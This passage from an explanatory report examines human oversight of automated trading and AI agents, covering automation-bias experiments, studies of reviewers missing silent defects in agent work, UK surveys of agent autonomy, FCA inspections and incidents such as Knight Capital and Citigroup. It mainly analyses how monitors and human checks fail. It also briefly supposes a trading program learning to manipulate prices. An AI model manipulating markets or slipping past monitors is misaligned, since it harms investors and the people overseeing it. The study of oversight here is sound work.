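The mechanisms also need different remedies. Giving the supervisor fewer other duties might fix inattention, but it won't teach him to run the system. Practice by hand preserves skill but does little for attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that practice alone does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Explaining the bias can still reduce it. When Skitka explained it to students, they followed a third fewer wrong instructions, and a reduction of that size would be useful in most control rooms.

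### The dispute over taking control

In 2014 four researchers combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. Roughly, the degree is low if a system collects and analyses information, higher if it recommends an action, and higher still if it also carries out the action. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but worsened performance when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

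The combined analysis used rank correlations, where +1 would mean that performance always rose with more automation and −1 that it always fell. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure came from only nine experiments, three of which found no effect. More automation seemed to harm performance after a breakdown much more in studies that compared systems that analyse information for a person with systems that choose the action. Few studies made that comparison, but it matters here because almost every fast trading program chooses the action.

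In these breakdowns, the automation stopped completely and the participants had to do its job themselves. The −0.34 is therefore evidence about taking over after an obvious failure, and it doesn't show that people take longer to notice a subtle one. A separate measure of how well people understood the situation, which counted some undetected faults, also fell as automation increased, but the results varied across the eleven studies, and two were in the opposite direction.

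Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In the one with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect on any outcome. They argued that the results might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours but be useless for designing a power station.

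*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear operating crews worked in a full plant simulator with varying amounts of automatic help in carrying out procedures. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and, by the measure used, understood the situation better.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the automatic procedure system kept working correctly, so there was little reason to expect the automation to make crews worse at dealing with the valve. They also pointed out that eight crews in each condition were too few to be confident that there was no difference, and that the crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop followed the predicted pattern. They accepted that it was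 still an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex workplaces.

The point about the valve is important for programming errors because a programming error is a fault in the automation itself, which the nuclear study doesn't test. But this leaves the prediction untested among such crews, and Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about the student volunteers still applies.

### People checking AI systems

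In the older experiments, a gauge always showed the correct answer. People who supervise an AI agent often have to work out what to look at, and paying more attention does not solve that problem.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on tasks that included silent defects, which are faults with no obvious sign. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they found varied a lot from task to task while their confidence stayed about the same, so their confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had checked the work properly.

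Attention and trust don't fully explain this. A lack of knowledge is a closer explanation, because a reviewer who did not do the work may never have known which test would be decisive.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer on their behalf. When participants read a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

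The gain in speed is real and should shorten the time it takes to detect the errors people do find. But a reviewer who is faster and more confident without being more accurate may approve a faulty action with less hesitation than before.

Some redesigns do better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations from the AI could make over-reliance worse, but they helped when checking the answer was easy compared with working it out from scratch. Deciding first is slow because the person has to do the work the machine was supposed to save, so it suits a doctor with 20 scans better than a broker with 20,000 orders. Making answers easy to check looks more promising for fast systems, where that is possible.

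### One fault in 10,000 actions

Suppose a program takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is faulty. Reviewers approve each action before it happens, spend 30 seconds on it, and catch 80 percent of the faults. These figures are invented, and 80 percent is generous compared with the 59 percent of events that Skitka's students caught when their aid missed them.

The reviews take 83 hours a day, which requires slightly more than ten full-time reviewers. Over a year of 250 working days, the reviewers catch 200 faults and miss 50. If they caught 59 percent, they would miss about 100. Each reviewer sees a fault roughly once every two weeks and spends the rest of the time approving correct actions. If the program took 1,000 actions a minute, like the brokerage program in the earlier example, the firm would need 500 people reviewing at all times.

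Reviewers also reject good actions by mistake, and because nearly all of the actions are good, a low error rate still produces many false alarms. If someone spends ten minutes investigating each rejected action, the daily figures look like this:

| Good actions wrongly rejected | False alarms per day | Share of rejected actions that are faulty | Time spent investigating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
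| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.8% | 16.8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 7% | 1.8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 44% | 18 minutes |

In the first row, an investigator would go through about 126 rejected actions for each real fault. Almost every alarm the reviewer raises is false, even though she is right about 99 percent of good actions. Once her colleagues start dismissing her alarms, the firm stops fewer than the 80 percent of faults she flags.

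Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. A second reviewer who checked everything and caught 80 percent of the faults that the first one missed would reduce the number getting through from 50 a year to ten, for twice the work. But this assumes that the two miss different faults, and that neither relaxes because the other is there. Skitka's pairs missed as many events as people working alone, which suggests that firms shouldn't count on that reduction.

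An automatic filter changes the numbers much more. If it flags 95 percent of the faults and 1 percent of the good actions, and a reviewer sees only the flagged actions, the reviewer has about 101 actions a day to check. This takes 50 minutes, and one action in 106 is faulty. The firm saves more than 82 hours of review a day but misses 60 faults a year instead of 50. Nobody looks at the faults that the filter treats as normal, so missing them is the same kind of error of omission that Skitka's students made.

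### From the simulator to the trading desk

Faults were far more common in these experiments than they are at work. Skitka's aid was wrong about 12 times in 100 events, or once every five or six minutes, which is 1,200 times the rate in the example above. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also occur with systems that were at least 99 percent reliable, but they tested nothing above 87.5 percent. Within the range they tested, the level of reliability didn't affect complacency. People probably watch even less carefully after months without seeing a fault, but these experiments don't establish that.

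The short time limit has the opposite effect. In both sets of simulator experiments, a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the experimenters counted a miss. Wrong orders don't disappear like that, so somebody will usually notice them eventually. The 41 percent miss rate therefore measures how often people failed to notice a fault within ten seconds, not the share of a firm's errors that stay hidden. A ten-second delay would hardly matter in a plant where a tank slowly leaks, but at 1,000 wrong orders a minute it means about 167 wrong orders.

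Traders and plant operators know their systems better than a student who has practised for ten minutes, and they have more to lose. They also have alarms for anticipated failures, such as the alarm that alerted Tyler Capital's staff after a ship cut the cables. But the review of complacency and bias found both problems in experts as well as novices. The nuclear study raises doubt about how large the effects are among trained crews, though it did not test a fault in the automation.

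*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) raises the broader objection that most controlled research on AI oversight has used artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, while research on how people supervise these systems at work is only beginning. The simplest result, that people with other work to do tend to miss faults the automation doesn't report, is the most likely to carry over to real workplaces. It describes an ordinary trading desk fairly well, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the volunteers being students. The exact percentages probably don't carry over.

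None of these experiments varied how fast the machine worked. They compared people who had an automatic aid with people who had none, or one kind of automation with another, and presented events at a pace a person could follow. Research on time pressure does not fill this gap, because *Stuck on Suggestions* describes its effect on automation bias as unclear and possibly different from task to task. The laboratory evidence is much stronger on reduced human involvement than on speed. The case that speed makes supervision fail rests mostly on arithmetic and on reaction times like those Baxter and Cartlidge cited.

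## What surveys and inspections show about human oversight in firms

The experiments show that people miss faults when they leave work to a machine, but they don't measure how much work firms leave to machines. Some of the most recent figures come from British finance, where two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), survey firms about their use of AI. The Bank of England published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October.

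According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80 percent had deployed agents and another 14 percent planned to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
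| --- | --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9 percent used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

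This doesn't mean people approve all the other trades, because a conventional trading program follows fixed rules and sends orders without human approval, and a firm need not count it as an AI agent. Beddington's figures from 2011 suggest that people in much of the stock market had moved from approving orders to watching programs long before anyone surveyed the use of AI agents.

The first row of the table, on decision support, is also limited evidence of oversight. It shows that a person formally makes the final choice, but not how carefully they check the advice. Skitka's students had the final choice too, and they followed most of their aid's wrong instructions.

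### Why the figures are hard to compare

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, who reported that 55 percent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. Of those uses, 24 percent were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but its designers intended a person to step in when a decision was critical or ambiguous. Only 2 percent of all uses were fully autonomous.

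The 2024 figure for full autonomy is 2 percent of uses, while the 2026 figure is 2 percent of firms, so we can't conclude from them that full autonomy stayed the same. If 100 firms each used AI in 50 ways, 2 percent of uses would be 100 uses. Those could all belong to two firms, or every firm could have one, so the share of firms with a fully autonomous system could be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent. The 2026 question also covered only agents, while the 2024 question covered every kind of AI.

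Neither figure is weighted by how much each system does, though one autonomous system might make ten decisions a day and another a million. Large firms also account for much of the AI use. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43 percent of all the systems in the 2026 survey and 62 percent of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

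The share of responding firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2026. The regulators cautioned against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. AI use has probably spread, but the surveys provide much weaker evidence that people now make fewer of the decisions.

The definition of autonomy can change the answer even more. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58 percent of all firms, almost 30 times the Bank of England's 2 percent. The two surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap probably comes from what counts as autonomy. Many people would call an agent autonomous if it carries out actions within predefined rules,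 and 46 percent of the British firms had agents like that.

### Systems that firms buy but don't fully understand

In 2024, 46 percent of firms that used AI or planned to use it said they only partly understood the technology, while 34 percent said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributed this largely to systems bought from other companies. Lewis Silkin reported that in the 2026 survey, 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 percent did so for systems from outside suppliers.

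DIGIT reported that outside systems made up 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. A system is highly material if, for example, it affects many customers or the firm's solvency. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that for such systems, 81 percent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation, but it won't help an employee notice when the system starts giving wrong answers. Relying on the same few suppliers also makes Allen's worry about shared mistakes more pressing.

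Firms also seem to put more effort into approving a system than into checking it afterwards, which is a poor way to catch latent errors. In 2026, 94 percent had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews. Legal 500 described these as controls on risks to data, so the figures may not show how many firms monitor what their systems do.

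The law firm Burges Salmon quoted a conclusion from a global survey of AI in financial services that "errors become harder to detect" when decision-making becomes more automated. If this conclusion rests on the opinions of firms, regulators and suppliers, it shows only that people in the industry believe it. Researchers could test it by asking firms how long they took to detect particular faults and how automated the decisions involved were.

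### Ten trading firms under inspection

Surveys rely on firms' descriptions of themselves, but inspectors can ask to see documents. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Officials read each firm's latest self-assessment of compliance with the algorithmic trading rules, its validation report and the supporting evidence. They then requested data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly in meetings with the firms.

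All ten firms had adequate automatic pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new programs slowly and in phases, and some sent small pilot trades first to see whether the program behaved as expected. The FCA also found that the firms' self-assessments were better than in its previous review in 2018.

Testing before release was less consistent. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. Some firms tested without a formal written policy. Firms that used another company's trading programs relied on that company's simulations, and sometimes did not have a good understanding of how it had developed them.

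Some firms' paperwork did not make clear who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, or their lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. If a program starts sending wrong orders and staff first have to find out who may change its limits, stopping it takes longer and the losses continue. Some firms also had no clear written definition of a material change, meaning a program change significant enough to require formal procedures. A programmer could then make a risky change without anyone realising that it needed more scrutiny.

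Firms differed most in the quality of their human supervisors. At some firms, compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, had very strong technical knowledge and strongly challenged the trading teams. At others, they knew too little about algorithmic trading to question what the programs did, and some had a weak understanding of how the pre-trade controls worked. Staff with these gaps can confirm that a control exists but may not notice that its limit is a hundred times too high.

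The clearest finding about staffing was that, in some cases, a small number of people had to handle a large volume of alerts for possible market abuse. These alerts might be the only warning that a program has learned to manipulate prices, which was Wellman's main worry, although they are not designed to find software faults. Some firms also lacked formal procedures for investigating the alerts, which often slowed investigations.

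The FCA did not say how many firms had each weakness, and in a group of ten, "some firms" could mean two or five. The FCA confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations (formal assurances about meeting the requirements) with two of the ten. It published no figures on how long the firms took to detect or stop a faulty program, and did not describe any test in which inspectors sent a bad order through a firm's systems. The review is therefore good evidence that these firms had pre-trade controls, but much weaker evidence about how well the controls would work during a failure.

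The FCA found similar problems in its later work on AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collected examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its work with them on testing AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so employees had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Others had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. These examples show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are.

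### Oversight on paper

Firms often say they keep a "human in the loop". The phrase could describe a trader who approves every order, a manager who approves only payments above £1 million, a technician who watches 50 agents on one screen, or a director who approved the system's rules last year. The trader can prevent a wrong order, but the technician can only limit the damage after it begins, and the director may not hear about it until the next day.

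In the 2024 survey, 84 percent of firms that used AI had one or more people accountable for their AI framework. These people have to answer for errors, but they may never see the system running. Most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies, which may be sensible for a large bank but does not show which of them can stop the system overnight.

Firms and regulators could describe an employee as human oversight even if she lacks the time to check a system or the authority to act on her doubts. If she can spare two hours a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, she has about seven seconds for each. She may also need a director's permission to halt a program that is making money.

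Firms also have reason to present themselves favourably. The lawyer Tom Whittaker noted that the 2026 survey was voluntary, and a firm with embarrassing gaps may prefer not to answer its own regulator's questions. The results describe only the firms that took part.

The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, not only in finance, and asked more directly about their ability to intervene. Forty-one percent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Sixty-five percent said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Just over half applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

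EY also reported that 99 percent of the organisations had experienced a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. This figure includes wrong actions that were blocked before they had any effect. EY did not measure severity, so an organisation that blocked every wrong action counts the same as one that lost millions.

### Fewer people per decision

Having fewer people per decision can weaken a firm's control, but it does not always do so. Suppose ten reviewers spend 30 seconds on each action, and the firm's volume then grows tenfold without new hires. The firm can still truthfully say that a person checks everything, but each check now lasts three seconds. Another firm might replace eight of its ten reviewers with an automatic limit on order size. It would probably stop oversized orders more reliably than before, though it might miss a normal-sized order for the wrong share, which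 an experienced reviewer could have recognised.

EY's figures give some support to this distinction. Only 6 percent of the organisations, roughly 105, reported that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among organisations whose agents had taken a wrong action, 77 percent of those in this group stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the others. Yet the group was also more willing to trust agents with financial transactions without prior human approval (54 percent, compared with 33 percent of the others). EY acknowledged that these are correlations. Better-run organisations may be better at both controlling and delegating, or confident leaders may give more flattering answers to every question.

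The evidence partly supports the premise that human involvement is shrinking. Much trading already runs without anyone approving individual orders, and many firms now let AI agents act within set rules. But few of the British firms have given agents broad freedom, and inspections found the trading firms' automatic controls stronger than the knowledge of some of the people supervising them.

Better records of errors that firms caught in time would help show whether control has weakened. Legal 500 reported that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If those reports include how long firms took to detect and stop each problem, regulators could compare automated systems with more closely supervised ones.

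## Trading errors that began inside one firm

Regulators have published detailed accounts of a few serious trading errors, some with events timed to the second. Unlike surveys of controls, these accounts show how long a particular firm took to notice its own error and how long it took to stop it.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start a new trading program for orders from individual investors. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares and wanted its customers to take part from the first morning, so its programmers wrote new code for its order router.

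The SEC traced the error to 2003, when Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the router, but left it on the servers, where an order with the right setting could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer and ended the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, for use in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated, but nothing activated it for seven years.

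The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old function was gone from every server. Technicians began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and one technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

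The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after some customers had sent orders for early trading. An internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

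When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order, along with positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new shares were coming from. Knight had no procedure for an emergency like this and no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

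In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders sent to those servers then also activated Power Peg. The SEC did not say when this happened or how much of the loss came afterwards. If the router spread orders evenly across its servers, the change raised the share of affected orders from one in eight to all.

Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during that time and the price moved by more than 10 percent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

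The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The TRADE, so Knight had to sell most of its unwanted shares at a loss. Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reported that, to survive, Knight took $400 million from investors in return for stock convertible into 73 percent of the company. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million.

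### Two things people get wrong about Knight

Many accounts put the loss at $440 million, the figure Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day, after trading out of the whole position. Knight later reported a trading loss of $457.6 million in its results for the quarter, reproduced in Finextra's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, and the SEC later found that the loss was more than $460 million.

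Several mistakes led to Knight's loss, so it is misleading to blame one bad line of code. The new code worked on every server that had it. A change in 2005 had made the old code, Power Peg, dangerous, and it became active because Knight reused a flag and a technician missed a server when installing the new code. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the loss. The SEC thought Knight could also have prevented it by retesting Power Peg in 2005, having someone double-check the installation, or treating the e-mails as warnings.

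The wrong orders continued for 45 minutes because Knight had no adequate check on what came out of the router, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Knight did check orders before they reached the router, but the 212 customer orders passed because they were valid. Another control limited the prices of child orders, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

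Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Knight's chain of small failures in a fast system resembles one, but reasonable care, such as having a second technician check the work, would have prevented it. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a test-data error lost it $7.5 million. It responded by changing the system that had failed and adding an item to a checklist, without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

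### Could anyone have enforced the limit?

In terms of the damage formula, Knight's error did modest harm per action but involved a very large number of actions. The firm lost about $115 per trade on average and made roughly 1,500 trades a second. That is about $10 million a minute, the figure Popper (2012) made famous using the earlier total. It is only an average, because the final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the shares.

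Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the shares piled up. The limit applied to the gross position, so it counted shares bought and shares sold short together. But no automatic control enforced it. The SEC's figures give a rough idea of how soon the account would have reached it:

- Position after 45 minutes: $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion
- Average growth: $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second
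- Time to reach the limit: $2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second = about 0.8 seconds

This assumes that the position grew at a steady pace, that the account was empty at 9:30, and that all of the unwanted shares went into it. If the position grew at only an eighth of the average pace at first, while one server was faulty, it would have reached the limit in about six and a half seconds. If the account already held positions, it would have reached the limit sooner. The final positions are also net figures, so they leave out shares that Knight bought and then sold again during the 45 minutes.

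If an automatic control had halted the router one second after the position reached $2 million, Knight would have held about $4.5 million of unwanted shares, assuming the position grew at its average pace. Knight actually lost about 7 percent of its final position, and at that rate it would have lost roughly $300,000. This estimate is probably too high, because Knight's own trading caused some of the price movements that hurt it, and building a much smaller position would have moved prices less.

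Nobody watching a screen could have done the same. Knight's main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. During heavy trading, its figures were also late and inaccurate. A better screen would have helped, but a person would still have needed time to read the number, rule out a display error and act. If this had taken ten seconds, the position would have been about $25 million, more than 12 times the limit.

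A person was too slow to enforce a $2 million limit but had plenty of time to save the company. If someone had disconnected the router after one minute, the position would have been about $150 million and the loss, at the same 7 percent, about $10 million. After five minutes, the loss would have been about $50 million. Both losses are far above $2 million, but Knight could probably have survived either.

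Knight's staff spent that time looking for the cause, whereas Tyler Capital's head of trading halted his program without knowing whether anything was wrong with it.

The case is therefore strong evidence that speed can make an error more damaging, but weak evidence that it makes an error harder to notice. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open. The SEC found that Knight failed to detect promptly how severe the problem was, and blamed this partly on Knight's monitoring tools. But people knew something was wrong for most of the 45 minutes.

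### Citigroup's $444 billion typing mistake

Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 began with a trader's typing mistake, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader, at the bank's London subsidiary, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

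A software fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. The price feed wasn't working that morning, and the program used −1 when it had no price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them. Using −1 for a missing price was itself a programming error, but it had no effect while the feed worked.

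At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One was supposed to report that the basket was worth more than $100 million. Because of the same missing data, it instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the basket's total value. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

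People had learned to click through the pop-up on ordinary days, which helps explain the carelessness. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, investigated the same error. Its *Final Notice* (2024) described an earlier, smaller problem in November 2020, after which a trader said that this type of pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank's internal auditors had also found in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings.

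Automatic controls stopped most of the sale. Limits that no trader could override blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trading system rejected another seven, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets. It sent the other 284 orders to an algorithm that sells shares in small pieces over the day, following the usual pattern of trading. While the algorithm was selling, four more controls suspended 242 of them, worth $163 billion.

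The automatic controls therefore blocked, rejected or suspended about 94 percent of the $444 billion, but the remaining 42 orders were still worth $24.6 billion, more than 400 times the sale the trader had intended. Largely because the algorithm worked slowly, it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled everything. It performed as the bank expected throughout, since nothing in its instructions distinguished a mistaken sale from an intended one.

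The bank's human monitors did not help stop the sale. The desk that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave, and another desk was covering. The monitoring system showed 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds of the start, but the covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff saw that European markets were falling, so they called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate risk team used software that filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

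The trader found the error at 9:07, just over ten minutes after the selling began, while looking at a different system. It should have shown a holding of $1.075 billion from the client's trade, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the sale took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The trader had made the mistake and was also the first to recognize it, probably because nobody else knew what the number should have been.

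The bank lost $48 million, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. Its New York desk had capped the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the cap was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same cap in London would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far, was less sensitive than it should have been. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

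A person at Citigroup entered the order, saw the warnings and confirmed it, so the error shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard. It is a poor example of people being too remote from a system.

### The bug that switched off its own alarm

The PRA's notice also describes a less famous Citigroup error, which is better evidence that automation can make errors hard to detect. In January 2021, the bank's technologists switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a bug, this also switched off a separate control against duplicate orders, as well as checks on volume and price, but nothing went wrong for about four months.

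In May, a client sent an order for a single stock, and the router began sending the exchange about 600 orders a second for that stock. The bank's risk staff did not notice, because their notifications came from the control that the bug had disabled. The exchange noticed at 14:27. An IT team at Citigroup got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the client's order by hand by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders.

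The PRA did not give a starting time, but at 600 orders a second, this many would take almost 30 minutes. The error probably began at about 14:15, about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it. Citigroup then needed up to 18 minutes to stop it. The PRA reported no loss, so the case is evidence about detection rather than damage. It closely resembles the example of the invented brokerage, whose automatic limit used the same corrupted prices as its trading program, except that here the fault removed the monitor completely.

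Faults that make a system do too little can be easier to catch. In the November 2020 incident, a software update wrongly put price limits on some of the bank's own orders. A trader noticed the orders were taking too long, asked a colleague and had the limits removed. The bank suffered only a minor loss.

### The auctions that never happened

Each morning, the New York Stock Exchange holds an auction for every listed security, matching accumulated orders to set its opening price. On 24 January 2023, it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities, the SEC found in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (6 March 2026).

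The trouble started the evening before, when staff turned on the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they mistakenly ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup on. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check of the backup failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff thought unfinished maintenance was the only reason and manually changed the result to successful.

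The main system started up just after midnight. About 40 minutes later, both systems tried to connect to the public feed of market-wide prices. The backup connected first for the 2,824 securities and sent a quote for each, with price and quantity set to zero. Another of the exchange's programs read these quotes from the feed and recorded that the exchange had already quoted the securities that day. Because of this record, the main system ran as if the auctions had already taken place.

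Staff came close to catching the error. They learned from alerts about mismatched data that both systems were running, and at 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. The restart deleted the false record, but the other program still had a copy and sent it to the main system about half an hour later. By 3:33 staff believed they had solved everything and had not thought to check the other program.

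At 9:30 the main system went straight to ordinary trading in the 2,824 securities. Without an auction, the first trades in some of them were at prices far from those elsewhere in the market. One company's share price swung by more than 27 percent within milliseconds. Market-wide rules automatically paused trading in 84 of the securities almost immediately.

The pauses were an obvious sign of trouble, but the exchange didn't discover until about 10:09 that it had skipped auctions. Staff first confirmed that prices had stayed at the limits long enough to trigger the pauses, but that didn't explain why the prices were wrong. At 9:48 the exchange published a notice that read "STATUS: NORMAL". Two minutes later an SEC official contacted the exchange, which attributed the pauses to the way a client had placed orders. At 10:53 the exchange still didn't know how many securities were affected.

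The monitoring system checked whether each security was open for trading, and they all were. Nobody had programmed it to check whether there had been an auction, so it showed no problem, like the gauge on Bainbridge's leaking tank.

The exchange later cancelled more than 4,000 trades and paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed losses. It also agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The exchange's owner told Bloomberg (2026) that it had compensated the affected firms promptly and improved its systems, and that the problem had not recurred. The exchange's monitoring now confirms that each auction has taken place, and a second person must approve any decision to mark a failed check as successful.

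As with Citigroup's error, people were heavily involved in this one. They ran the wrong commands, overrode a check, restarted a system and announced that everything was fine. The auctions failed because people made these decisions with incomplete information about what the machines were doing.

### Errors that stopped within seconds

Supporters of automatic controls could point to Infinium Capital Management, a Chicago trading firm, as a case in which a control halted a faulty program almost immediately. On 3 February 2010, an employee was testing a new strategy in the live market when an error in a configuration file made it send 6,767 orders to buy crude oil futures in about three seconds. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action*, the firm had bought 4,612 contracts within 24 seconds of the first order. Infinium or the exchange cancelled the remaining orders.

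Reuters' *Runaway algo shows new rules needed* (2010) reported that a firm's runaway oil-trading program was shut down after five seconds. But according to International Business Times' *High-frequency oil trader fined for runaway trades*, the employee had relied on a safety system to stop uncontrolled orders, and it malfunctioned. The quick shutdown therefore isn't evidence that the safety system worked, and the error still cost the firm about $1 million.

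The Goldman Sachs case is clearer evidence that a control can catch an error. On 20 August 2013, the bank mistakenly sent out thousands of options orders priced at $1. The SEC found that automatic blocks shut off outgoing messages when their rate passed a set level, and that an employee then lifted several of the blocks. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reports that he believed he had the authority to do so and that nobody objected. About 16,000 wrong orders reached the exchanges, and some 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the open, although Goldman tried to cancel the orders.

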